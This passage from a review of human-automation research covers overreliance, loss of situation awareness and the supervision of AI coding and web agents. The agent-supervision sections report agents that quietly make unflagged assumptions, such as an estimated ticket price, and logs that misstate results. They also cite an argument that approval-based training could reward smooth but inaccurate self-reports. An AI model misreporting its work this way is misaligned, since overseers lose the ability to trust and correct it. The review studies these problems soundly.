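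These comments are the main evidence that people retained little, since the comparison shows only that the planner did not help them retain more. Das and colleagues also can't tell whether people never fully understood the situation or understood it and then forgot. They suggest asking about a problem right after the click and again at the end of the scene.

In Endsley and Kaber's task with moving boxes, students at one level of automation understood the situation well but recovered badly from failures. The drone study found better performance without better beliefs. Neither performance nor awareness is therefore a good substitute for measuring the other. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, also measured awareness with AI advice, but their participants made ten separate decisions with no time limit, and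 nothing changed while they thought.

Performance on the late problems looks most like an out-of-the-loop effect. By the last part of a scene, the standard assistant had used up its speaking time, so it announced none of the 332 problems that arose then. Participants missed more than half of them, although the numbers were on the screen. But nobody in the study worked without an assistant, and people who had never had one might have missed just as many among 24 changing numbers. The result shows how much an alert helps, but testing whether relying on alerts does harm would require comparing these participants with an unaided group on the same late problems.

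### Choosing from fewer actions

An AI can also help by ruling out bad actions and leaving the choice among the rest to the person. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues tested this with 1,600 people, who each played ten rounds of a wildfire game. The map had 100 squares of forest. On each turn the player put out the fire in one burning square, and the remaining fire then spread at random to neighbouring squares, more readily where the trees were dense. The score was the number of healthy squares left at the end.

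An AI trained on the game rated every burning square. The system greyed out the squares with low ratings, and the player chose from the others without knowing which one the AI preferred. With ratings scaled from 0 to 1, a square stayed available if:

rating + W ≥ best rating − ε

W is a small random bonus, and ε sets how much freedom the player has. When ε is 1, the player can choose any burning square. When ε is close to 0, the player can usually choose only the square the AI rates highest.

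Players did best when ε was about 0.1, performing 29.65% better than people who could choose any square and 2.31% better than the AI alone. The researchers' measure was close to a count of the squares that burned, so the first figure means players lost roughly 30% fewer squares.

Players seem to have added some judgement, since picking at random from the AI's shortlist would probably have produced worse results than always taking its first choice. But the score measures the player and the AI together, so it can't show how much players understood. A player who had no idea where the fire would spread could still do well, because the AI had already removed the worst moves. The score also can't measure overreliance in the usual sense, because players couldn't overrule the AI if it greyed out the best square.

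The game was dynamic in that a poor choice on one turn led to the loss of squares later. But the fire spread only after the player moved, and the map showed everything that mattered, including how much longer each square would burn. Someone who took over on the tenth turn would know as much about the fire as the person who had played the first nine. For linked decisions to produce a loss of awareness, the person must also need information that is no longer on the screen, or have too little time to catch up.

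Straitouri and colleagues did not lift the restriction partway through a game, but players had different amounts of freedom in different games, and the researchers published a record of every move. Other researchers could use this record to check whether people played worse with full freedom after several tightly restricted games. Because each game began with a new fire, worse play would point to missed learning or changed habits rather than lost awareness.

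### Supervising an AI agent

AI agents carry out many steps towards a goal on their own. A coding agent, for example, can plan a change to a program, edit the files, run tests and revise its work. Supervising an agent resembles process control in that much of the agent's intermediate work is hidden unless the supervisor looks for it, and early steps affect later ones.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about working with AI agents. One had learned not to leave an agent alone for long, because it would make an important technical decision in one part of a project, then make a conflicting decision hours later. Each decision might look sensible by itself, so the developer has to know about both to see the conflict, much as Bainbridge's plant operator has to remember opening a valve.

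Most of the developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They divided jobs into small pieces and reviewed each result afterwards. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the small pieces made watching seem unnecessary. Dividing the work this way makes a long task more like a series of one-shot cases, but it works less well if reviewing each piece separately can't show whether the pieces fit together.

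### The argument that oversight harms the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. Developers can't test everything an agent might do before they release it, and people who read only the final output miss some kinds of error, so someone has to follow the work as it happens. But an agent produces more text than a person can read, and it may ask for permission so often that the person stops considering the requests. People who approve work think about it less than people who do it, and they get less practice as the agent improves, so they lose track of the situation and eventually lose the skills they need to judge the work.

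According to the paper, training could make this worse. If developers treat users' approval as a sign of good work, and tired users approve anything that reads smoothly, training will favour agents that write smooth accounts of what they did.

Mitchell and colleagues' position paper presents no new data. It draws on research on automation, studies of people who use AI for writing and programming, and users' own reports. That evidence makes several steps of the argument plausible, but the main claim is about change over time. Testing it would require measuring the same supervisors before and after months of work with agents, ideally with a comparison group who did the work themselves. Researchers have followed doctors over time in colonoscopy, but the evidence is mixed. The training loop is a prediction, and it depends on how developers use approvals.

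The argument also groups the slow loss of skill with lapses that can begin within an hour, such as skimming permission requests. Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both, including reviewing related actions in batches, planting known errors to see whether people catch them, auditing past approvals and regularly doing the work without AI. They give no results from agent supervision to show which ones work.

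They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a longer plan unfolds. This difference is a good reason not to assume that people will adapt as easily to agents, but it does not show that they won't.

### How well people catch an agent's mistakes

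In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured supervision directly. Each of 36 people used a coding agent for six short programming tasks, and the code had to pass automatic checks before they could hand it in. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the checks fail in two others, and had a silent defect that they missed in the remaining two. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

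Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 tasks, but often their checks could not have revealed the defect. In one task, for example, the program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it, much as some students in the Berlin life-support simulation failed to take in the readings they opened.

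Participants showed some sign of adapting. After they saw how their first three solutions had performed, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the last three. They did not check more often, but more of their checks were relevant. Practice may explain part of the gain.

A visible failure seems to have made people more careful only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so this is weak evidence that one success is enough to make people relax.

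These misses may not be out-of-the-loop effects. The agent delivered one complete function at a time, and participants had the code and requirements in front of them and did not have to keep up with an ongoing process. No participants wrote the functions without the agent, so we can't tell whether people would have overlooked the same problems in their own code. The study mainly measures how well people perform when the AI is wrong, in a task where checking its work is hard.

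Supervision was closer to process control in the first of three small studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). Twelve employees of a technology company ran three jobs at once with an agent that used a web browser. One job was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived out of state, which affects the price. Two participants noticed this, one because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

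That last detail resembles the missed conflicts in simulated air traffic control, where the student had no on-screen cue for when to look. But the aquarium study had no comparison group that did the sums by hand, and some participants may have cared little about the answer.

People sometimes realize what they want only while watching an agent work. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), users who had asked an agent to buy toothpaste often didn't think to name a brand until they saw the agent choosing the wrong one. If they had seen only the finished order, they would have realized this too late to change it easily.

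### Pausing the work and reading the record

An operator who takes over a power plant has to catch up while the plant keeps running, but a person supervising a coding agent can usually stop it, spend half an hour reading what it has done, and then let it continue. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) describes an interface with a button that pauses a computer use agent. The user can work on the web page during the pause, and the agent then resumes from the page as the user left it. A slider lets developers of such agents step back through earlier actions.

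Pausing the agent removes much of the harm that comes from a slow response. If a developer takes 12 extra minutes to understand a half-finished program, the only harm is a 12-minute delay. But pausing can't reverse what the agent has already done, such as sending private data to a stranger, and prices may change or colleagues may edit the same files during the pause.

Pausing helps people recover from a problem they have noticed, but it does not help them notice it. Participants in the programming study could take as long as they wanted, but nothing prompted them to keep looking when they missed the silent defect. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on those tasks, compared with 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect.

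A record of the agent's steps can help with both problems, if people can use it. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) presents VibeTrace, a tool that draws a long run as a branching diagram with errors in red. In its example, a user sees that the agent finished its research but failed to build a web page, finds the errors responsible and gives the agent permission to save files. The user can also start a new branch from an earlier point, which isn't possible with a chemical reaction. But the tool can mark an error in red only if the software registers it as one, so an estimated ticket price would look like any other step.

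Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested how well people judge an agent's finished run from its record. In their final study, 12 people decided whether an agent's answers were right. Half the time they saw the agent's ordinary list of steps and screenshots, and half the time a new display that added a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

| | Ordinary record | Record with checklist |
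|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Time to identify a wrong answer as wrong | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy was too small to mean much with 12 people. The new display helped people find errors faster, but it also seems to have made them more confident when they were wrong. In an earlier study by the same team, people often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable. An overview of the process can apparently reassure people even when the details contain errors.

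An agent's work is hard to check partly because the agent often writes the record of it. One participant in the first study believed a log that listed three items in a shopping cart when the cart held two. The checklist had the same weakness, because the researchers marked a requirement as met whenever the agent reported meeting it. The changed files, the contents of the cart and the results of a test are better evidence because they don't depend on the agent's description. Bainbridge's operators had to deal with faulty instruments, but they did not usually have to read an account of the plant's actions generated by the plant itself.

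Even an accurate record takes work to understand. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they knew agent-written code only superficially. One spent a long time changing a font size because they had not written the code. Another developer found it easier to stop an agent that had gone off course and start again than to redirect it. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 12 worried about losing their own understanding of the code, and 11 preferred the agent to check in at important milestones. Regular check-ins might let people rebuild their understanding in stages, before there is too much to read, but users' preference for check-ins is not evidence that this works.

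These reports are consistent with an out-of-the-loop effect, but anyone who inherits a stranger's code has the same difficulty. An experimenter could tell these explanations apart by stopping an agent halfway through a software task and asking people to finish it by hand. Some would have supervised the agent from the start, some would have written the first half themselves, and some would be seeing the agent's code for the first time. All of them could read the full record while the work was paused. If the supervisors took as long as the newcomers, supervision would have given them no useful picture of the work. If they took longer than the people who had written the first half, the difference would measure what the supervisors lost by leaving that half to the agent.

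## Which trade-offs carry over and which do not

The tasks in these experiments differ in many ways besides whether the situation keeps changing. The table compares ten of the tasks on features that could affect how people cope when automation fails.

| Task | Situation changes? | Evidence hidden? | What fails | Failure announced? | Time scored? | Competing tasks? | Awareness measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
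| Air traffic (Griffiths and colleagues) | Yes | No | Automation misses a conflict | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Moving boxes | Yes | No | Automation stops | Comes at random | Yes | No | Yes |
| Life support, 56 students (Manzey and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, behind clicks | One diagnosis is wrong, then the aid is off | Only when the aid is off | Yes | Yes | Not directly |
| Nuclear procedures | Yes | Spread over a control room | A valve in the plant sticks | No | Yes | Yes | Indirectly |
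| Delivery drones (Das and colleagues) | Yes | No | Assistant stops naming problems | By a tone at most | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hostile ship (Patton and colleagues) | Only when the person moves | Earlier moves are | Some highlights are wrong, then the aid is off | Only when the aid is off | Moves counted | No | No |
| Routes with an expert system | Probably not | No | Advice disappears | Obvious | Yes | No | Yes |
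| Aircraft pairs with advice | New pair each time | No | Advice is wrong | No | Yes | No | No |
| Classified excerpts | No | No | Suggestion is wrong | No | Yes | No | No |
| Programming with an agent | No | Until a test reveals it | Code has a silent defect | No | Yes | No | Confidence only |

When the automation fails in the tasks that keep changing, it mostly stops or leaves something undone, while in the tasks made of separate cases it mostly gives a wrong answer. The air traffic simulation and the classified excerpts therefore differ in the kind of failure as well as the kind of task, and the air traffic students also had other duties.

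The moving-box task and the expert-system route task are the closest match. In both, the researchers measured awareness and timed people's responses after the automation stopped helping, and people had no other task to do. The main difference is that the boxes moved, whereas each route decision was probably independent of the others. Some automation made people slower to take over in both tasks, but more automation reduced people's understanding only in the route task. A comparison of two tasks with different subject matter can't settle the question, but it is a reason not to attribute every slow recovery to lost awareness.

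### A one-shot model with no awareness to lose

Simple arithmetic can produce the same pattern as the lumberjack effect. Suppose someone labels photographs with an aid that is right 90% of the time. With probability f, they accept its label without examining the photograph. Otherwise they ignore the aid and judge alone, with an accuracy of 0.7. Their accuracy is then:

- when the advice is right: f + (1 − f) × 0.7
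- when the advice is wrong: (1 − f) × 0.7
- overall: 0.9 × f + (1 − f) × 0.7

| f | Right advice | Wrong advice | Overall | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

If f rises from 0.5 to 0.9, overall accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.88, while accuracy on wrong advice falls from 0.35 to 0.07. In 100 photographs, the person gets about 11 more right among the 90 with correct advice and about three fewer among the ten with wrong advice. Routine performance improves and performance on failures gets much worse, even though the person has no ongoing situation to lose track of.

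In the model, if the aid disappears, the person's accuracy is 0.7 whatever f was. This result depends on the assumption that people judge as well after a long period of accepting labels as they did before. The investment experiment shows that this assumption can be false, because people who had predictions learned less.

In the model, following the aid more often (raising f) gains correct answers in proportion to 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and loses them in proportion to 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The person therefore benefits unless an error on wrong advice does more than about 3.9 times (0.27/0.07) as much harm as an error on right advice. In general, this threshold is the aid's odds of being right divided by the person's odds of being right without it.

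In Strickland and colleagues' study, people judged aircraft pairs with an aid that was right 90% of the time. People alone were right 89% of the time, so the threshold was only about 1.1. The scoring penalized accepting wrong advice nine times as heavily as rejecting right advice. Accepting the aid's answers without checking them would have been a poor strategy in that task, but it can be a good one when the aid is much more accurate than the person and all errors do equal harm.

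### Where the one-shot model is too simple

The model assumes that the person's own accuracy is the same on cases the aid gets wrong as on the rest. But some cases, such as blurred photographs, could be hard for both the person and the aid. Suppose the person is still right 70% of the time on average, but only 40% of the time when the aid is wrong. Their accuracy on wrong advice then falls from 0.20 to 0.04 as f rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Overall accuracy doesn't change, because it depends only on the person's average. But the person would have got 60% of the cases with wrong advice wrong without any aid, so counting their errors on those cases would greatly exaggerate how often the aid misled them.

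The aid may also make mistakes that people find easy to spot. In the experiment with dark and light cells, people working alone were right 96% of the time on the samples that the AI got wrong.

A constant f doesn't fit the aircraft data well either. Wrong advice lowered accuracy from 89% to 73%. In the model, this drop would mean that people followed 18% of the advice unexamined (f = 0.18). At that rate, right advice would have raised accuracy to 91%, but accuracy rose to 94%, which would require an f of about 0.45. The cell experiment has the same mismatch, with an f of about 0.32 on wrong advice and 0.77 on right advice.

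One explanation is that people accept advice more readily when they are unsure. They are more often unsure on cases they would have got wrong without advice, so right advice helps more and wrong advice does less harm than the model predicts. In the aircraft task, people also answered no faster with right advice than with none, which is evidence against their accepting advice without checking it.

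Models in which evidence builds up over time can represent this more gradual influence. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* explains how to build Strickland and colleagues' model and combine it with models of other mental processes. People may also mix the two ways of using advice. Patton and colleagues interpret the results in *Automated decision aids* as a mixture of blindly following the aid and deliberately contradicting it. The simple model is therefore best used to show that the lumberjack pattern can arise without people losing awareness, not to estimate what people did.

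### A picture that goes out of date

In a dynamic task, people also depend on what they learned earlier. Suppose the situation has a 0.05 probability of changing each minute, and any change makes the operator's picture of it outdated. The probability that the picture is still current after t minutes is 0.95^t, which is 0.90 after two minutes and 0.36 after twenty. In a one-shot trial, all the evidence appears with the case, so the picture is current by definition.

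We can extend the model to cover a case where the automation stops and the operator has to act at once. If the operator responds correctly 70% of the time when their picture of the situation is current and never when it is outdated, their chance of responding correctly is 0.63 if they last looked two minutes ago and 0.25 if they last looked twenty minutes ago. This drop does not depend on how readily they accept advice, so it would be the same for an operator who never follows a recommendation without examining it.

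If the operator has time to look again, they can update their understanding of the situation and return to 0.7. The loss then appears as a delay, as in the air traffic simulation, but would appear as errors under a tighter deadline.

The figure of 0.05 should cover only changes the operator doesn't expect. Bainbridge's plant operator, who opened a valve and expects the temperature to level off, still has a useful picture while the temperature changes. The model also treats every change as equally serious, but in real traffic a change in one aircraft's course leaves most of the controller's picture intact.

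Automation makes an operator's knowledge of the situation more out of date if the operator looks less often, but it can also free up time to look. This may be why students understood the moving boxes better when the computer chose which to eliminate. In a joint article, *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013), Wickens writes that the trade-offs of automation are "far from inevitable" and suggests that clear displays can protect performance when automation fails. He cites an experiment with a remotely operated rover, in which sounds and visual cues about the automation improved performance and reduced the loss of awareness. Such cues help an operator quickly update outdated knowledge of a situation, which someone looking at a single photograph does not need to do.

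### Overreliance as proof of lost awareness

The meta-analysts counted accepting wrong advice as a sign of lost awareness. In the one-shot model, people accept wrong advice without losing awareness, so the error alone can't show what caused it.

The inference is also weak in dynamic tasks. Manzey and colleagues expected more automation to increase both errors after wrong advice and trouble with manual work. In the life-support simulation, only the trouble with manual work increased, although the groups were too small to be certain of either result. If lost awareness caused both problems, one would expect them to increase together.

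The share of people who follow wrong advice can also vary widely between similar tasks. Manzey and colleagues report that it was 21% in one earlier life-support experiment and 75% in another, although the aid in both experiments raised the alarm and gave a diagnosis. A measure that varies this much is a poor guide to how well people are following a process.

Conversely, an operator who has lost track of a process won't necessarily accept wrong advice, because uncertainty may make them check more. In the sleep experiment, students checked more at night, although some had more trouble working by hand.

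To show that lost awareness caused an error, researchers would need to find that people who had lost awareness made the error more often. Parasuraman and Manzey's argument for a shared cause in attention is a reason to look for this link, but evidence of overreliance alone doesn't establish it.

### A null result taken as reassurance

In the one-shot model, people who have used an AI to classify scans do just as well without it as people who never had it, at every value of f. If this were also true of real people, it would be good evidence that they could still judge a scan, but it would not show that they could take over a process they had been monitoring. Each new scan gives them current information, so they never have to act on outdated information.

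*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* links complacency to competing tasks, which most one-shot experiments also lack. Even if participants check advice carefully when they have nothing else to do, a busy operator might not.

Results from separate cases are still useful as a warning. *Operator selection for human-automation teaming* found that skill at judging isolated aircraft pairs partly predicted how well people intervened. Someone who can't tell whether two aircraft will conflict when they are the only ones on the screen is unlikely to do better in a full sector, though someone who can tell may still not look at them in time.

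A null result in a dynamic task doesn't show that advice on separate cases is harmless, either. The procedure system in the nuclear experiment never recommended a wrong step, so the crews' results aren't evidence that operators or radiologists would reject one.

Good performance with a working assistant can also be misleading. In the drone experiment, people with the planner were better at telling real problems from false ones, and were not just clicking more often, but their beliefs at the end of a scene were no more accurate than the other group's. Das and colleagues point out that this matters if someone later has to hand over, explain or review the work. It may not matter for a person whose only job is to catch each problem as it arises.

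### Middle levels of automation for classifiers

Someone who follows the advice to choose a middle level of automation might have a classifier show three possible labels instead of one, or might require a person to approve each label.

The route experiment gives little support for asking people to approve an AI's choice. Manzey and colleagues report that after the expert system failed, the group whose system had chosen a route and waited for consent slowed down the most. That is a middle level of automation, and many classifiers work the same way.

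Manzey and colleagues recommend middle levels of automation specifically where people need to maintain manual skills. A person labelling photographs may instead need to maintain the skill of recognising what is in them. Showing three suggested labels doesn't guarantee that they practise this skill, since they can accept the top one every time. Regularly including photographs with no suggested label would make practice more certain.

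Whether an aid should show three labels or one depends on how much harm different errors do. In Textor's taxi task, showing only the best pairing instead of the best three gained about eight correct answers per 100 decisions when the aid was right and lost about 2.2 when it was wrong. Showing three would be better only if an error made when the aid was wrong did more than about 3.6 times as much harm as an error made when it was right.

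Some of the reasoning behind middle levels of automation carries over to one-shot classification. Leaving the choice to people was meant to keep them thinking about it, and people can also stop thinking about a photograph once they see the AI's label. Asking people for their own answer before showing them the label addresses this directly, without requiring a less capable AI or a different level of automation.

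### Remedies that need time for a second look

In Kunar's mammogram experiment, which used still images, it helped people to get advice only after they had made their own assessment. In two later experiments, Manzey and colleagues found that time pressure made decisions worse, and that an aid reduced this harm only if its advice came after the person's own assessment. Even then, the person and aid together mostly did worse than the aid alone. The result supports giving advice second only when people have time for both steps.

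In live control, the situation may change while the controller reconsiders a recommendation. An instruction to reconsider every recommendation might improve each decision but still leave the controller further behind events.

The drone experiment shows how short the available time can be. An alert that named a problem in full took 2.8 seconds to speak on average, and by then the numbers on the screen had changed. The planner's shorter alerts took 1.7 seconds. Measured from the start of the alert, people clicked on the right number about half a second sooner with the short alerts, although they needed more time after the alert ended to work out what it meant. For about three alerts in ten, they responded before the assistant had finished speaking. If the assistant had waited for their own assessment before every alert, many would have come too late.

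Short alerts have their own risk because they rely on people already knowing part of the message. A full explanation might be safer when people have longer to decide.

Some remedies that help with dynamic tasks don't help when each case is separate. A graph of recent temperatures helps a plant operator see where a process is heading, but a record of the last twenty animals classified doesn't help anyone identify the next one. Practice without the aid can help in both settings, provided that people practise the skill they would need if the aid failed.

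### Is "loop" the wrong metaphor?

The phrase "human in the loop" encourages people to move between these settings without checking what they have in common. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that "loop" is a poor metaphor for most AI decision systems. In a control loop, sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions to the equipment, and the sensors then detect the result. A person can be part of that loop by monitoring the process and changing the instructions.

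Most decision systems lack the feedback path of a control loop, and adding a person to approve the AI's recommendations doesn't create one. These systems draw information from many sources, and their decisions don't normally feed back to those sources. For example, if an AI recommends rejecting a loan application and a bank employee agrees, the employee may never find out whether the applicant would have repaid.

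Wilson and colleagues also distinguish a control loop from an information loop, which is what someone means when they ask a colleague to keep them "in the loop". A person can be in the information loop without being able to act. Wilson and colleagues think Endsley and Kiris mainly meant the information loop when they described people as out of the loop. If so, the term fits an operator who has lost track of a plant much better than someone with a whole photograph in front of them.

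The paper raises the concern that the metaphor hides what the human reviewer does and enables "humanwashing", in which companies suggest that a system is safe without evidence. It also argues that a nominal reviewer can affect people's legal rights, because some protections in European data law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. It cites the 2024 meta-analysis, in which people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. This is good evidence that adding a reviewer doesn't guarantee an improvement, but the same analysis found that people with AI did better than people alone.

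The best reply is that decisions and control are not separate kinds of activity. Richard Jagacinski, in the joint article with Hancock and colleagues, describes a control task as a sequence of decisions in which each decision's effects determine the context for the next. A doctor who chooses a treatment, observes the patient's response and revises the diagnosis is in a loop, even if software recommended the treatment. So is a developer who lets an agent run tests, reads the results and redirects the agent.

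Jagacinski also explains why such sequences need a different measure of success. Researchers usually score separate decisions as right or wrong, whereas control theory describes how stably and efficiently a whole sequence reaches its goal. A pilot who makes several reasonable corrections, each slightly late, can make an aircraft oscillate, and average accuracy across separate decisions would not reveal this problem.

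Wilson and colleagues accept that a real loop exists when people's corrections help to train an AI, but argue that this kind of learning isn't designed to provide oversight and that such systems are not close to being used in high-stakes decisions. The first argument is convincing, because a correction that improves next month's model doesn't protect the person affected by today's decision. The second is less relevant to coding agents, because developers already use agents that act, receive results and act again.

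The loop metaphor is therefore wrong for a single label on a photograph, but it can be accurate for a series of decisions that affect one another, if the result of one decision reaches the person in time to change the next. Even then, calling the person "in the loop" is not evidence that they have the information, time or authority to correct a mistake.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

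An experimenter could separate these explanations by combining the air traffic simulation with the comparisons missing from the table. Participants would learn to control the sector by hand until they reached a set standard. Half would then continue by hand for 20 minutes, while the other half used automation that labelled each pair of converging aircraft "conflict" or "safe" and resolved the conflicts.

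A tone would then signal that everyone had to work by hand. Half of each group would continue with the same aircraft. The other half would switch to a recording of another participant's traffic in a sector they had never seen, so that the same conflicts would arise in traffic that was familiar to some people and new to others. The table gives invented results to show how the comparison would work.

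| Time to resolve the next conflict | Same sector | New sector |
|---|---|---|
| Had worked by hand | 10 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Had used automation | 20 seconds | 21 seconds |

Nobody has a picture of the traffic in the new sector, so the three-second gap there would reflect lost practice and changed habits. The gap in the original sector is ten seconds, and the other seven would reflect people's failure to keep a picture of the traffic while the automation was working. Lost practice alone would produce the same gap in both sectors, while a lost picture alone would produce no gap in the new one.

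Participants would also judge isolated aircraft pairs before and after the session. If those who had used automation became worse at this, or improved less than the others, they would probably have lost skill or missed some learning. If not, the gap in the new sector would more likely come from how they searched the screen. An eye tracker could record how long ago each person last looked at the two aircraft in a conflict. According to the dynamic model, people in the same sector should respond more slowly the longer ago they looked. Questions asked right after some responses would show what participants knew before they had time to forget it.

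A separate set of participants would be tested for overreliance. Their automation would stay on and wrongly label one conflicting pair "safe". Some would see moving traffic, and others a frozen sector with no time limit. People without automation would judge the same traffic, to show how many would have missed the conflict anyway. If the wrong label caused as many extra errors in the frozen sector as in moving traffic, neither a changing situation nor time pressure would be necessary for overreliance.

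For another group, the automation would stop without a tone. Their extra delay, compared with people who heard the tone in the same sector, would measure how long they took to notice the failure. Each person should face only one such failure, because they would then expect another. Repeating the experiment without the routine duties of accepting and handing off aircraft would show which of these losses depend on competing tasks.

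The experiment would need roughly 800 participants if each person contributes to only one cell of the table. Griffiths and colleagues used 204 people to compare two groups, and estimating the difference between two gaps with the same precision takes about four times as many. Repeating announced switches with the same people could reduce that number, but a session of an hour or two would still be too short to detect a loss of skill that happens over months.
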